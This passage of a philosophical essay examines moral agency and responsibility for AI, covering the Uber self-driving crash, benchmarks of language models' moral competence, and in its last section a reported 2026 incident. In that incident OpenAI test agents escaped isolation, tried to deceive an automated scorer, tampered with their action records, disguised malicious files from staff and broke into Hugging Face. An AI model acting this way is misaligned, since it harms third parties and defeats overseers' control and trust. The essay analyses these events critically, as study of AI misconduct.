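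The car was therefore exempt from blame, however badly it drove. A more accurate classifier would have made it safer but would not have given it any of the missing abilities.

### Moral agency without responsibility

A self-driving car could be a moral agent, even without a mind, under the definition that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argued that something is an agent if it and its surroundings affect each other (interactivity), it can change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and it can change the rules by which it operates, for example by learning (adaptability). They call such an agent a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil.

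They separate this kind of agency from responsibility. They argue that a search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something morally good, although nobody thinks the dog is responsible as a person would be. An artificial agent could likewise be the source of something morally bad, and the appropriate response would be to modify it, disconnect it or delete it.

The Uber car was interactive and, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, autonomous. Whether it was adaptable depends on how one describes it. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software rewrote its own rules while driving, but Uber's engineers changed them between versions. If the car and its engineers count as one system, that system adapted. Floridi and Sanders accept that the answer varies with the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. Critics object that this seems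 to let the observer decide whether something is a moral agent.

A more basic objection is that their definition leaves the term "moral agent" with little meaning. If calling something a moral agent no longer implies that others can fairly hold it responsible, the term covers the sow of Savigny and probably most animals that can learn and do harm. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems matter morally but are not moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own, only purposes that their designers and users give them.

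Floridi and Sanders can reply that they are changing the concept on purpose, so that people can call a machine's behaviour bad and do something about it without first finding a guilty person. The DMV did more or less this when it took Waymo off the freeways. But regulators can already call a machine dangerous and say that it caused harm, which is all they need for this purpose. Calling it a moral agent adds only the suggestion that it could be to blame, which Floridi and Sanders reject. The label could also help a company shift attention from its own decisions to its product.

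### The responsibility gap

If the car is not responsible, it seems somebody else ought to be. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what some machines do. He started from the traditional conditions of knowledge and control, under which people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it well enough and influence it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets these conditions. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine fails even though the operator followed the instructions, and the operator is responsible if they misused it.

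A learning machine changes the rules it follows while people are using it. Some learn by trial and error, so they must make mistakes to improve, and a mistake does not show that anyone programmed them badly. Matthias concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control such a machine well enough to be responsible for what it does. He thought society would have to either accept a responsibility gap or give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic.

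Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and the more the aircraft chooses for itself, the less its choices reflect what they wrote. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The aircraft chose it, but nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer, and Sparrow thought that only a being that can be punished can be responsible. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for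 the deaths in it.

Herzberg's death is not a good example of the gap Matthias described. People at Uber decided that the software would discard an object's past movements and wait before braking hard, and they chose to run the car without Volvo's emergency braking. They could have changed these decisions earlier, and they did change them after the crash. Like the Camp Fire, the death seems to have resulted from several people's decisions. Matthias's argument would fit better if a car had learned on its own to ignore people pushing bicycles and no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed this.

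### Whether there is a gap

Both arguments set a high standard for control. A woman who lets a vicious dog loose in a park cannot predict whom it will bite, but she is responsible for the bite because she knew it might bite someone. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be responsible for that harm, even though the weapon selects its own targets. If the commander knew the risk and could have kept the weapon on the ground, he is still responsible for the deaths.

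This is convincing when people knew about the danger or should have known. It does not cover cases in which a company tested its machine carefully and had no reason to expect what the machine did. One could call these accidents, like the injection by the nurse whose vial had the wrong label. Sparrow's example is different because a human pilot who bombed the surrendering soldiers would have been to blame, and replacing the pilot with a machine removed that person. A defender of the gap can say that this is the problem. Such a gap is a real possibility, but only if everyone who built, tested and used the machine was careful, which was not true in Tempe.

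In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard also rejects the gap, but for a different reason. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that involves more than finding a culprit. People can ask a company to explain itself and expect it to put things right. They can also respond to the machine in some of the ways they respond to each other, for instance by correcting it. This last suggestion is weaker, because correcting a machine that understands nothing is just repairing it.

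In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which they think need different remedies. The first arises when nobody can be blamed for a harm, and the second when nobody can explain to the people affected what happened. The third arises when officials cannot account to the public for a system, and the fourth when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm. Only the first gap concerns blame, so convicting somebody may leave the others open.

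Their distinctions fit the Tempe crash well. Vasquez's conviction gave people someone to blame, and the car's data explained what happened. But Arizona had no process for checking the safety of a test programme before it began, and Uber lacked staff with a background in safety management. Convicting Vasquez fixed neither problem. Rules that make companies prove their cars are safe before anyone rides in them address both more directly.

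John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) argues that when someone dies, people want to find a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. A robot cannot satisfy this desire, and the people behind the robot may not have done anything bad enough to deserve much punishment. Compensation does not satisfy the desire either, because it does not make anyone suffer for what they did. Danaher warns that people may then look for a scapegoat, although he also suggests that the gap could be an opportunity to rely less on retribution. The hanging at Savigny shows how far people may go when they badly want a culprit. It would be better to leave the desire for punishment unsatisfied than to punish an engineer for more than she did.

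### Whom people blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people divide blame between human drivers and automated cars. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver controlled the car, and the secondary driver could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine, so the researchers could compare the same mistake by each.

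In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver wrongly intervened and killed the pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed the driver who had made the mistake, whether human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In these cases, when a human and a machine shared control, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

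The second kind of story closely resembles the Tempe crash, in which the software failed to avoid Herzberg and Vasquez failed to take over. The experiment cannot show that this bias affected the prosecutors, who also knew about the television show. But Awad and colleagues worried that juries would react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggested setting safety standards through legislation instead of court cases.

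People are not generally lenient towards machines, however. In two further studies, *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared a car driving itself with a human driving alone. Participants blamed both less in more difficult situations, but they blamed the automated car more than the human driver, even in situations that might be harder for a machine. These results are probably a better guide to how people would judge a fatal robotaxi crash, because a robotaxi has no driver inside to share the blame.

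## Language models tested for moral competence

The software in the Uber car could not represent that running someone over is wrong. A large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and produces answers word by word, can explain why it is wrong, list the people who would grieve, and compare what Kant and Bentham might have said about the driver. It therefore seems at least halfway to grasping that an act is wrong, a condition the car clearly failed to meet.

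Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues had people compare a language model's moral evaluations with those of humans in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). The readers could often tell which evaluations were the model's, but they rated those as better. They preferred the model's by a wider margin for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of convention, the distinction that psychologists have used to test psychopaths. But a model, like a psychopath, may only have learned which acts other people condemn.

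### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and her colleagues published *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* in *Nature*. Its central distinction is between moral performance and moral competence, as co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). A competent model gives appropriate answers and bases them on the morally relevant considerations.

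Suppose two models recommend giving a donated liver to the sickest patient. One does so because the patient will die without it, and the other because texts about transplants usually favour the sickest. The models will agree until the sickest patient is too ill to survive the operation, and in that case the second model may still recommend that patient. Haas and colleagues think that evidence of moral competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably when many people depend on it.

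Wolf's idea of competence also included acting on moral considerations, but a model taking a test has nothing to do except answer.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. One is the facsimile problem, a term also used in Stanford's lecture notes *Moral evaluations*: a good answer may be a copy of somebody else's reasoning. Models learn from a large part of the internet, so their training data probably includes most of the moral puzzles that people have devised, along with the arguments about them. Haas and colleagues propose asking about situations that are not in that data. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn this as incest, although no relatives had sex.

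Moral verdicts also depend on many features of a situation at once, which Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want researchers to write scenarios with replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not, and to check whether models can tell which details are relevant.

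The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, so a single answer key would mark some reasonable answers wrong. Better questions can't remove this problem, and Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. The problem is greater for questions about what children owe their parents than for questions about whether a carer may trick a confused old man out of his savings.

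May does not believe current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He mainly argues that nobody yet has the right tests. The absence of such tests is a good reason to distrust claims that models have "moral expertise", but it is not evidence that they lack competence.

### The unplugged telephone

Many tests do part of the moral work for the model. Here is an invented scenario of the usual kind:

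> Nadia runs a care home. Mr Osei, a resident with dementia, wants her to witness a will that leaves everything to Tom, a carer who has been keeping him from his family. Should she sign?

The same scenario could also leave the moral features for the reader to find:

> Nadia runs a care home. On Thursday, while a plumber is working on the boiler, Mr Osei asks her to witness his new will. He calls her Grace, as he did at breakfast. Tom, his favourite carer, has typed the document and found a pen, and he jokes that he will finally be able to fix his car. Mr Osei says it is a pity that his daughter never rings any more. His telephone is on the windowsill, unplugged, next to some tulips. Nadia has a meeting at three. Should she sign?

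In the first version, the words "dementia" and "keeping him from his family" make the answer almost obvious. In the second, the reader has to connect the wrong name, the unplugged telephone and the joke about the car, and ignore the boiler and the tulips. Tom may also have unplugged the telephone for an innocent reason, such as cleaning the windowsill. A competent adviser would tell Nadia to find out more before signing anything.

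In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested models on scenarios of both kinds. They asked each model to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them by dividing 100 points among them, explain why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help.

In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered 12 scenarios from earlier publications. The researchers kept the best human answer to each scenario, then recruited 590 other people to compare pairs of answers and choose the better one for each task. In the comparison questions, the researchers called the writers of both answers "participants".

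No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. GPT-4o did best, beating them on four of the five, but its lead was modest. The researchers' estimate implies that assessors would prefer its list of moral features to the lay person's about 58 times in 100.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded language. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. Professional philosophers also wrote answers this time, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. The table compares how well the models and lay people identified the morally relevant features.

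| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better | No clear difference |
| o1 | Better | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most. On the same estimate, assessors would prefer its list to the lay person's about 53 times in 100 in the first experiment but only 41 times in the second. Claude and Gemini also did worse than lay people at weighing the features. None of the models differed clearly from lay people at explaining why features mattered or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than them at spotting missing information. The models were therefore mostly weak at noticing what mattered.

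The result is important but less clear than it looks. The two experiments used different stories, so something besides hiding the moral features may have made the second set harder for models. A better test would give models the same story in both versions, as with Nadia. The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. They may have no special skill at this, or the assessors may have been unable to recognise it, in which case the assessors' opinion of the models is also less informative. The researchers also told the models to look for morally relevant features, a hint that Nadia does not get.

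Newer models from the same companies have also superseded all six models in the paper, which Kilov and colleagues first released in June 2025.

Tests with hidden features are rare. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral abilities. They found only one that gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to pick out what mattered. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training. All but one of the 69 asked for verdicts, 33 asked for any justification, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also worked on the experiments with hidden features, so they could be expected to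 think such tests matter. But their counts suggest that high scores from those years mostly show that models can solve moral problems that someone has already identified for them.

### When the wording changes the verdict

A competent adviser would give Nadia the same advice whether the options were "(A) sign, (B) refuse" or "(A) refuse, (B) sign". Models have often failed this sort of test. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices in moral dilemmas depended on how the researchers presented the options. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the answer. Haas and colleagues mention another study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply.

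Other irrelevant changes have similar effects. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the question was whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to do it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the research group MINT, describes a study of 1,730 dilemmas in which both options were defensible. Even the best models gave the same answer only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the researchers rephrased a dilemma.

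If new labels alone reverse a model's verdict, the morally relevant facts cannot have settled it. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that even professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them. When two options are almost equally good, a trivial influence may change even a competent judge's verdict. The results for dilemmas are therefore less worrying than those for clear cases such as Mr Osei's will, where the plumber's crying should not change anyone's mind.

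MINT also reports a different sort of inconsistency, from a 2024 study in which researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 which moral values they endorsed and then had them judge concrete cases. The endorsed values explained 1 to 10 per cent of the variation in the judgements, compared with 17 to 38 per cent for humans. If a model calls honesty very important but doesn't judge lies more harshly as a result, it has probably learned to state values and to judge cases as two separate ways of talking. Both models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

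### Grading the reasoning

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues designed the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025) to grade the reasoning about a dilemma rather than the conclusion, since good people can reach different conclusions. It contains 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, for example about whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. In others, an AI system must itself decide what to do. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. In Nadia's case, an expert might give +3 for noticing that Tom would benefit from the will and −2 for advising her to sign to avoid a scene.

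Another language model checked which criteria each response met. The main results are for thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. Fourteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 2.5, satisfied an average of 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 47.9 per cent of those about logical process. Logical process means explaining how conflicting considerations bear on each other. These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives lower averages of 77.5 and 41.5 per cent. In a scenario about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that pupils who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in tournaments.

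These scores may show that models have learned to sound harmless without learning to reason, but they may also reflect differences in how hard the criteria are to meet. Avoiding a harmful statement is easier than explaining how two duties interact, and a model can satisfy a negative criterion by not mentioning the subject. Some companies also release only summaries of their models' thinking traces, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 26.9 per cent for logical process may partly reflect what the summary left out.

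It is also unclear what a good score would be. For 30 of the scenarios, moral philosophers wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning, in about 500 words each. Their averages were 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The length limit made it hard for them to cover everything, but because they got only about half marks, a similar score does not show much about a model.

Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underestimates models for a related reason. The experts wrote lists of considerations, but the models wrote essays, and a good essay does not mention everything. So they also asked models to write lists of criteria. On 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89 per cent of what the experts had included, GPT-5.4's 88 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84 per cent. The same models' essays had scored about 70 per cent. On the scenarios where the experts' lists seemed most distinctive, the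 models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' lists. However, many of the models' unique points concerned how to present the reasoning rather than the moral problem.

They then checked whether the experts had followed the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They judged that 44 per cent of 11,450 criteria broke this rule. After they rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from 2026 but no longer their makers' newest.

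The reanalysis gives strong evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that models reason well. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, so two of the models under test helped to set the standard. Very small models did almost as well as the best ones. Llama 3.2 3B's lists covered 81 per cent of the experts' points, and Gemma 3 4B scored 89 per cent under the new criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude from this that even small models have enough moral knowledge. An equally good explanation is that the test had become too easy to distinguish between good reasoning and a long list of plausible concerns. Zhu and Lazar also accept that a model could do well on the test and still miss what matters in a less tidy situation. *MoReBench*'s scenarios are mostly ready-made dilemmas, so the new scores do not show whether 2026 models would notice the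 unplugged telephone.

### The case for competence

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, go further and claim in passing that the best models "already exhibit considerable normative competence". Their main argument is that an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's sense, which requires two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand and apply principles of justice and to act because of them, not merely in accordance with them. The other is the ability to form and pursue an idea of what is good in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not believe that any current system has either power.

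Some writers argue that language models are already partly morally competent. Models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate exam. They can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases and combine them in a reasoned judgement, and they do this more consistently than most people when a case is reframed. They can also govern their behaviour by a long constitution, such as the one Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which describes a character and values as well as rules.

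The exam is the weakest evidence, because a good facsimile of moral competence could also explain theories. The claim about new cases conflicts with the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge in a footnote that models fell below human level when the relevant features were unclear. They give no figures for their claim about consistency, which may be true of recent models but was not true of many earlier ones. The constitution is more interesting because it concerns what a model does. But a model may act well only because its constitution tells it to, just as a soldier may be kind only because his field manual tells him to be.

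Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer this last worry by pointing out that Kant thought nobody could be certain of acting from duty even in their own case, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine. In their view, a citizen who acts from principles of justice is distinguished by keeping to them when it no longer suits him, so a system that did the same in every relevant situation would also be acting from the principles, whatever was going on inside it. Its reliability might come from training, written instructions or software that blocks forbidden actions.

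The last possibility shows what is wrong with this answer. If one of JoJo's ministers secretly intercepted every cruel order he gave, JoJo's government would treat its prisoners decently in all circumstances, but JoJo would be no more competent than before. JoJo and the minister might together count as a competent system, but only because the minister understands why the orders are cruel. Reliable good behaviour is therefore evidence of competence only if it comes from recognising the relevant reasons.

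Sceptics say that current models' answers to moral questions do not show moral competence. MINT concludes that models have learned which moral conclusions sound defensible without acquiring the processes by which people reach them. Kilov and colleagues compare this with a machine that predicts how people answer arithmetic questions. The machine would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and predicting people's answers perfectly would not show that it could do arithmetic.

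The comparison is helpful but not conclusive. Someone trying to predict how good mathematicians would answer new problems might have to learn mathematics to do it reliably. Similarly, a model might acquire some grasp of morality because that was the best way to predict what thoughtful people write about it. Whether a particular model has done so is a factual question. Lazar has contributed to both sides of this debate, having worked on the sceptical experiments, the favourable reanalysis and *Artificial Persons*.

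### Evidence that would tell them apart

The most practical evidence would come from changing one detail at a time. Tom's joke and the missing calls would be less suspicious if the will left everything to a hospital, but replacing the tulips with roses would make no difference. A model that understood the problem should change its judgment after the first change and keep it after the second, regardless of the wording and format, and should do the same in unfamiliar situations. One success would prove little, but success becomes harder to explain as imitation when the situations are less like the training text.

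Tests would also be better if they didn't ask moral questions. A researcher could give the model the longer story and ask it only to draft a note confirming that Nadia had witnessed the will. A competent assistant would mention the telephone without being asked what was morally relevant. A model that reported a problem with every will would fail, because it must also draft the note when nothing is wrong.

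Researchers can look inside a model in ways they cannot with a person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite work in which researchers found internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts and altered them to see how the output changed. Suppose that weakening a model's representation of Mr Osei's confusion removed its objection to the will, while weakening its representation of the tulips did not. This would show that the objection depended on the right fact, but not that the model treated the fact as a reason, since a simple alarm that reacted to signs of confusion could depend on the same fact. The model would also have to respond sensibly to other facts about Mr Osei, for example by withdrawing the objection if an independent lawyer had already confirmed that he understood the will.

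The strongest evidence of moral competence, as with a psychopath, would be the model giving up a goal, unprompted, to spare someone harm. A written test cannot provide this evidence, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Philosophers who think that moral understanding requires feeling would say that a model could meet all these conditions and still lack that understanding.

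### The model as a suspect

A model that answers a question about Nadia harms no one unless a real Nadia follows its advice. Producing an answer is probably not an act in the sense that pouring poison is, and at most it resembles giving advice. The model can often describe what would happen if she signed, so it has some of the knowledge an adviser needs, but it may have missed the facts that matter most.

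It remains unclear whether a language model can grasp that something is wrong. The experiments show that models can usually name the considerations that make an act wrong, though older models often missed them or gave more weight to irrelevant details. No one has shown that Duane or the sow could identify such considerations, and neither could discuss them. But Duane may have felt something when Lola cried out, so the model is not obviously closer than Duane to the poisoner in every respect.

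Tests of moral reasoning are even weaker evidence of whether a model could refrain from an act because it was wrong. Snoswell and colleagues think that models understand moral concepts far better than they can act on them. If so, a model might explain correctly why Nadia should not sign and then help Tom forge her signature. A refusal to help him would not settle the question either, because it might be a trained response to the word "forge".

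People apply norms to these models when they say that a model ought not to give dangerous advice. Snoswell and colleagues also talk this way, but explain that they mean only that a failure could justify blaming the user or the developer. On this reading, the norm applies to the model much as the villagers' norm applied to the sow. The model usually had an acceptable alternative, which was to give better advice, but that matters for blame only if the norm was addressed to the model.

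The model seems to do best at answering for itself, because it can give reasons on request and respond to criticism of them. But these may not be the reasons behind its verdict. MINT describes a study of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill people unless someone diverts it. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences when they explained the choice afterwards. People also make up reasons after the fact, but they can still be held to them. If George tells Martha that he bought carnations because the roses had wilted, she can remind him of this next year when the roses are fresh. It is harder to hold a model to its explanation if asking at a different time produces a different one.

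## AI agents that broke into another company's systems

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal in steps. These agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Tests of moral judgement show little about whether a model would act on its answers, but these agents acted for several days and wrote down their reasoning as they went.

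### The attack

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task told an agent to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The instructions warned that any other method would count as a failure. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that the intended method cannot work on 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, which left many agents with an impossible task.

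*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had also worked out how to get the secret codes without doing the tasks. They thought this was not enough, because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained improperly.

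Hundreds of agents therefore began looking for ways to deceive the scorer. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up a scorer that read the record, so an agent could have got full marks just by handing in its code.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

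People at OpenAI made serious mistakes, and the harm could have been prevented even if the agents themselves were blameless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI called the attack a failure of alignment (making a model's goals match what its makers intend) as much as of security. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. But the agents under test ran with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

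### What the agents were after

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The list of motives did not include a wish to damage Hugging Face. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

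The agents are therefore more like a student who breaks into an office to look for an exam paper than like the poisoner, who wanted his partner dead. On Strawson's view, this does not excuse them, because indifference to the office's occupants can also justify resentment. But indifference in this sense requires more than failing to mention somebody, since the Uber car had no concern for Herzberg either and nobody would call it callous.

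Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but could give the group useful information. One agent promised to do this, tried to put it off, and went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its word. Its recorded reasoning mentioned fairness.

The agent that hesitated may have given something up out of concern for the others, but there are other possible explanations. It had already seen its code, and others had told it that the scorer would fail it anyway, so it may have thought it had little to lose. A researcher at OpenAI also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Moreover, the beneficiaries were other agents trying to cheat, and even real loyalty to them would not be evidence of concern for those they harmed.

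### Forbidden or wrong

The agents acted in a fuller sense than the Uber car did, since they made plans, divided up the work and changed course when a plan failed. The transcripts suggest that they also knew what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found many agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and none concluding that it was part of it. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This was less clear in late July, when Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task.

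An agent can know that something is off limits without grasping that it is wrong, so the agents' attempts at concealment don't necessarily show a guilty conscience. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent managed it, though apparently only in small tests. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was always about getting past the automated scorer. An agent would have the same reason to hide anything it expected the scorer to fail it for, even something as harmless as using capital letters.

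A few agents also put misleading descriptions on malicious files, apparently to keep people at Hugging Face from becoming suspicious. This deception of humans shows only that the agents expected those humans to stop them. The Australian High Court reasoned similarly about the boy who silenced his brother.

Some agents also used moral words. One asked whether a powerful method was ethical as well as whether it was within the task. These are different questions, so an agent that asks both may understand more than a list of prohibitions, but it may just have learned that the two phrases often appear together. Another agent found that it could delete or restart machines that Hugging Face was using, and held off because of the ethical risks. It went on using stolen credentials, so it was not simply obeying the rules. A person with moral understanding would also distinguish between looking around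 and breaking things. However, the agent also noted that interfering with the machines was not part of its task, which weakens the case that it was showing moral understanding.

### Agents that held back

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part in the attack. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined the attack.

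The refusal shows that an agent of this kind could refuse to break in, but it is weaker evidence that any particular attacker could have done so. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one agent in several hundred might refuse by chance. Researchers could investigate this by restarting the agent many times from just before its decision, sometimes changing the scenario so that Hugging Face had invited the attack. If the refusals disappeared when Hugging Face consented, they would depend on consent, which is morally relevant.

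The agents also showed restraint in a smaller matter. One suggested to the others that it email a researcher to ask for access to private data. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one that had found a way into Hugging Face's systems. A human burglar can also have scruples about lying, but it is odd to object to a polite email and not to a break-in. This suggests that the agent had learned to avoid certain kinds of act without a steady grasp of what was wrong with them.

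In roughly 1,300 transcripts, no agent warned a human, though between three and six considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no way to reach anybody and did not look for one. This counts against them, although OpenAI might have made reporting easier by giving them somewhere to do it. Even the agent that refused to join seems to have told nobody and let the others continue.

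All the agents could acceptably have reported that the task was impossible. They would only have failed a test, so their excuse was much weaker than the hungry lion's. The norm against breaking into other people's systems clearly applied to OpenAI, but it is less certain whether it applied to the agents. Unlike the sow of Savigny, they could state the norm and recognise cases of it, but a norm applies to an agent as a moral requirement only if the agent can follow it for moral reasons.

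### How far to trust the record

As with a model's explanation of a moral verdict, the reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that determined its act. Sarma (2026) points out in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that training can reward reasoning and conclusions together, so that a model learns to write reasoning that fits a conclusion it would have reached anyway. Researchers have found models doing this when the wording of a question pushed them towards an answer. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This could be the reasoning that determined its decision or a rationalisation written to fit it.

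There is some reason to trust these transcripts more than an explanation given afterwards, because the agents wrote down their plans before carrying them out. They also tried to disguise their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, and one seemed to think its thoughts might not be recorded. This makes the transcripts good evidence of motive, much as a fraudster's frank private diary would be. But people can deceive themselves in a diary, and a model may have no settled motive to report.

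The investigation had limits. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 per cent of the attackers. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI let them publish only 30 extracts of the original reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. The refusal to join the attack is among the paraphrases, so outsiders cannot check the exact wording of the most important passage. OpenAI had also asked for the analysis and restricted it to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), although it did not pay METR or Redwood.

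The record is therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to do and fairly good evidence that they had information about what was allowed, but poor evidence of whether they gave any weight to moral considerations.

### Freedom without moral understanding

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a computer program might be able to choose. Some people would say that it cannot, and that none of this matters as a result. On List's account, anything has free will if it acts on goals and on beliefs about the world, it has more than one course of action open to it, and its goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. The last condition means that it would have acted differently without those goals and beliefs, and would act the same way with them in similar circumstances.

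List's test is whether we need to see the system as making choices to explain its behaviour well. He thinks a chess computer fails because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well. Human beings pass because we could hardly explain why people vote or keep promises without mentioning goals and choices.

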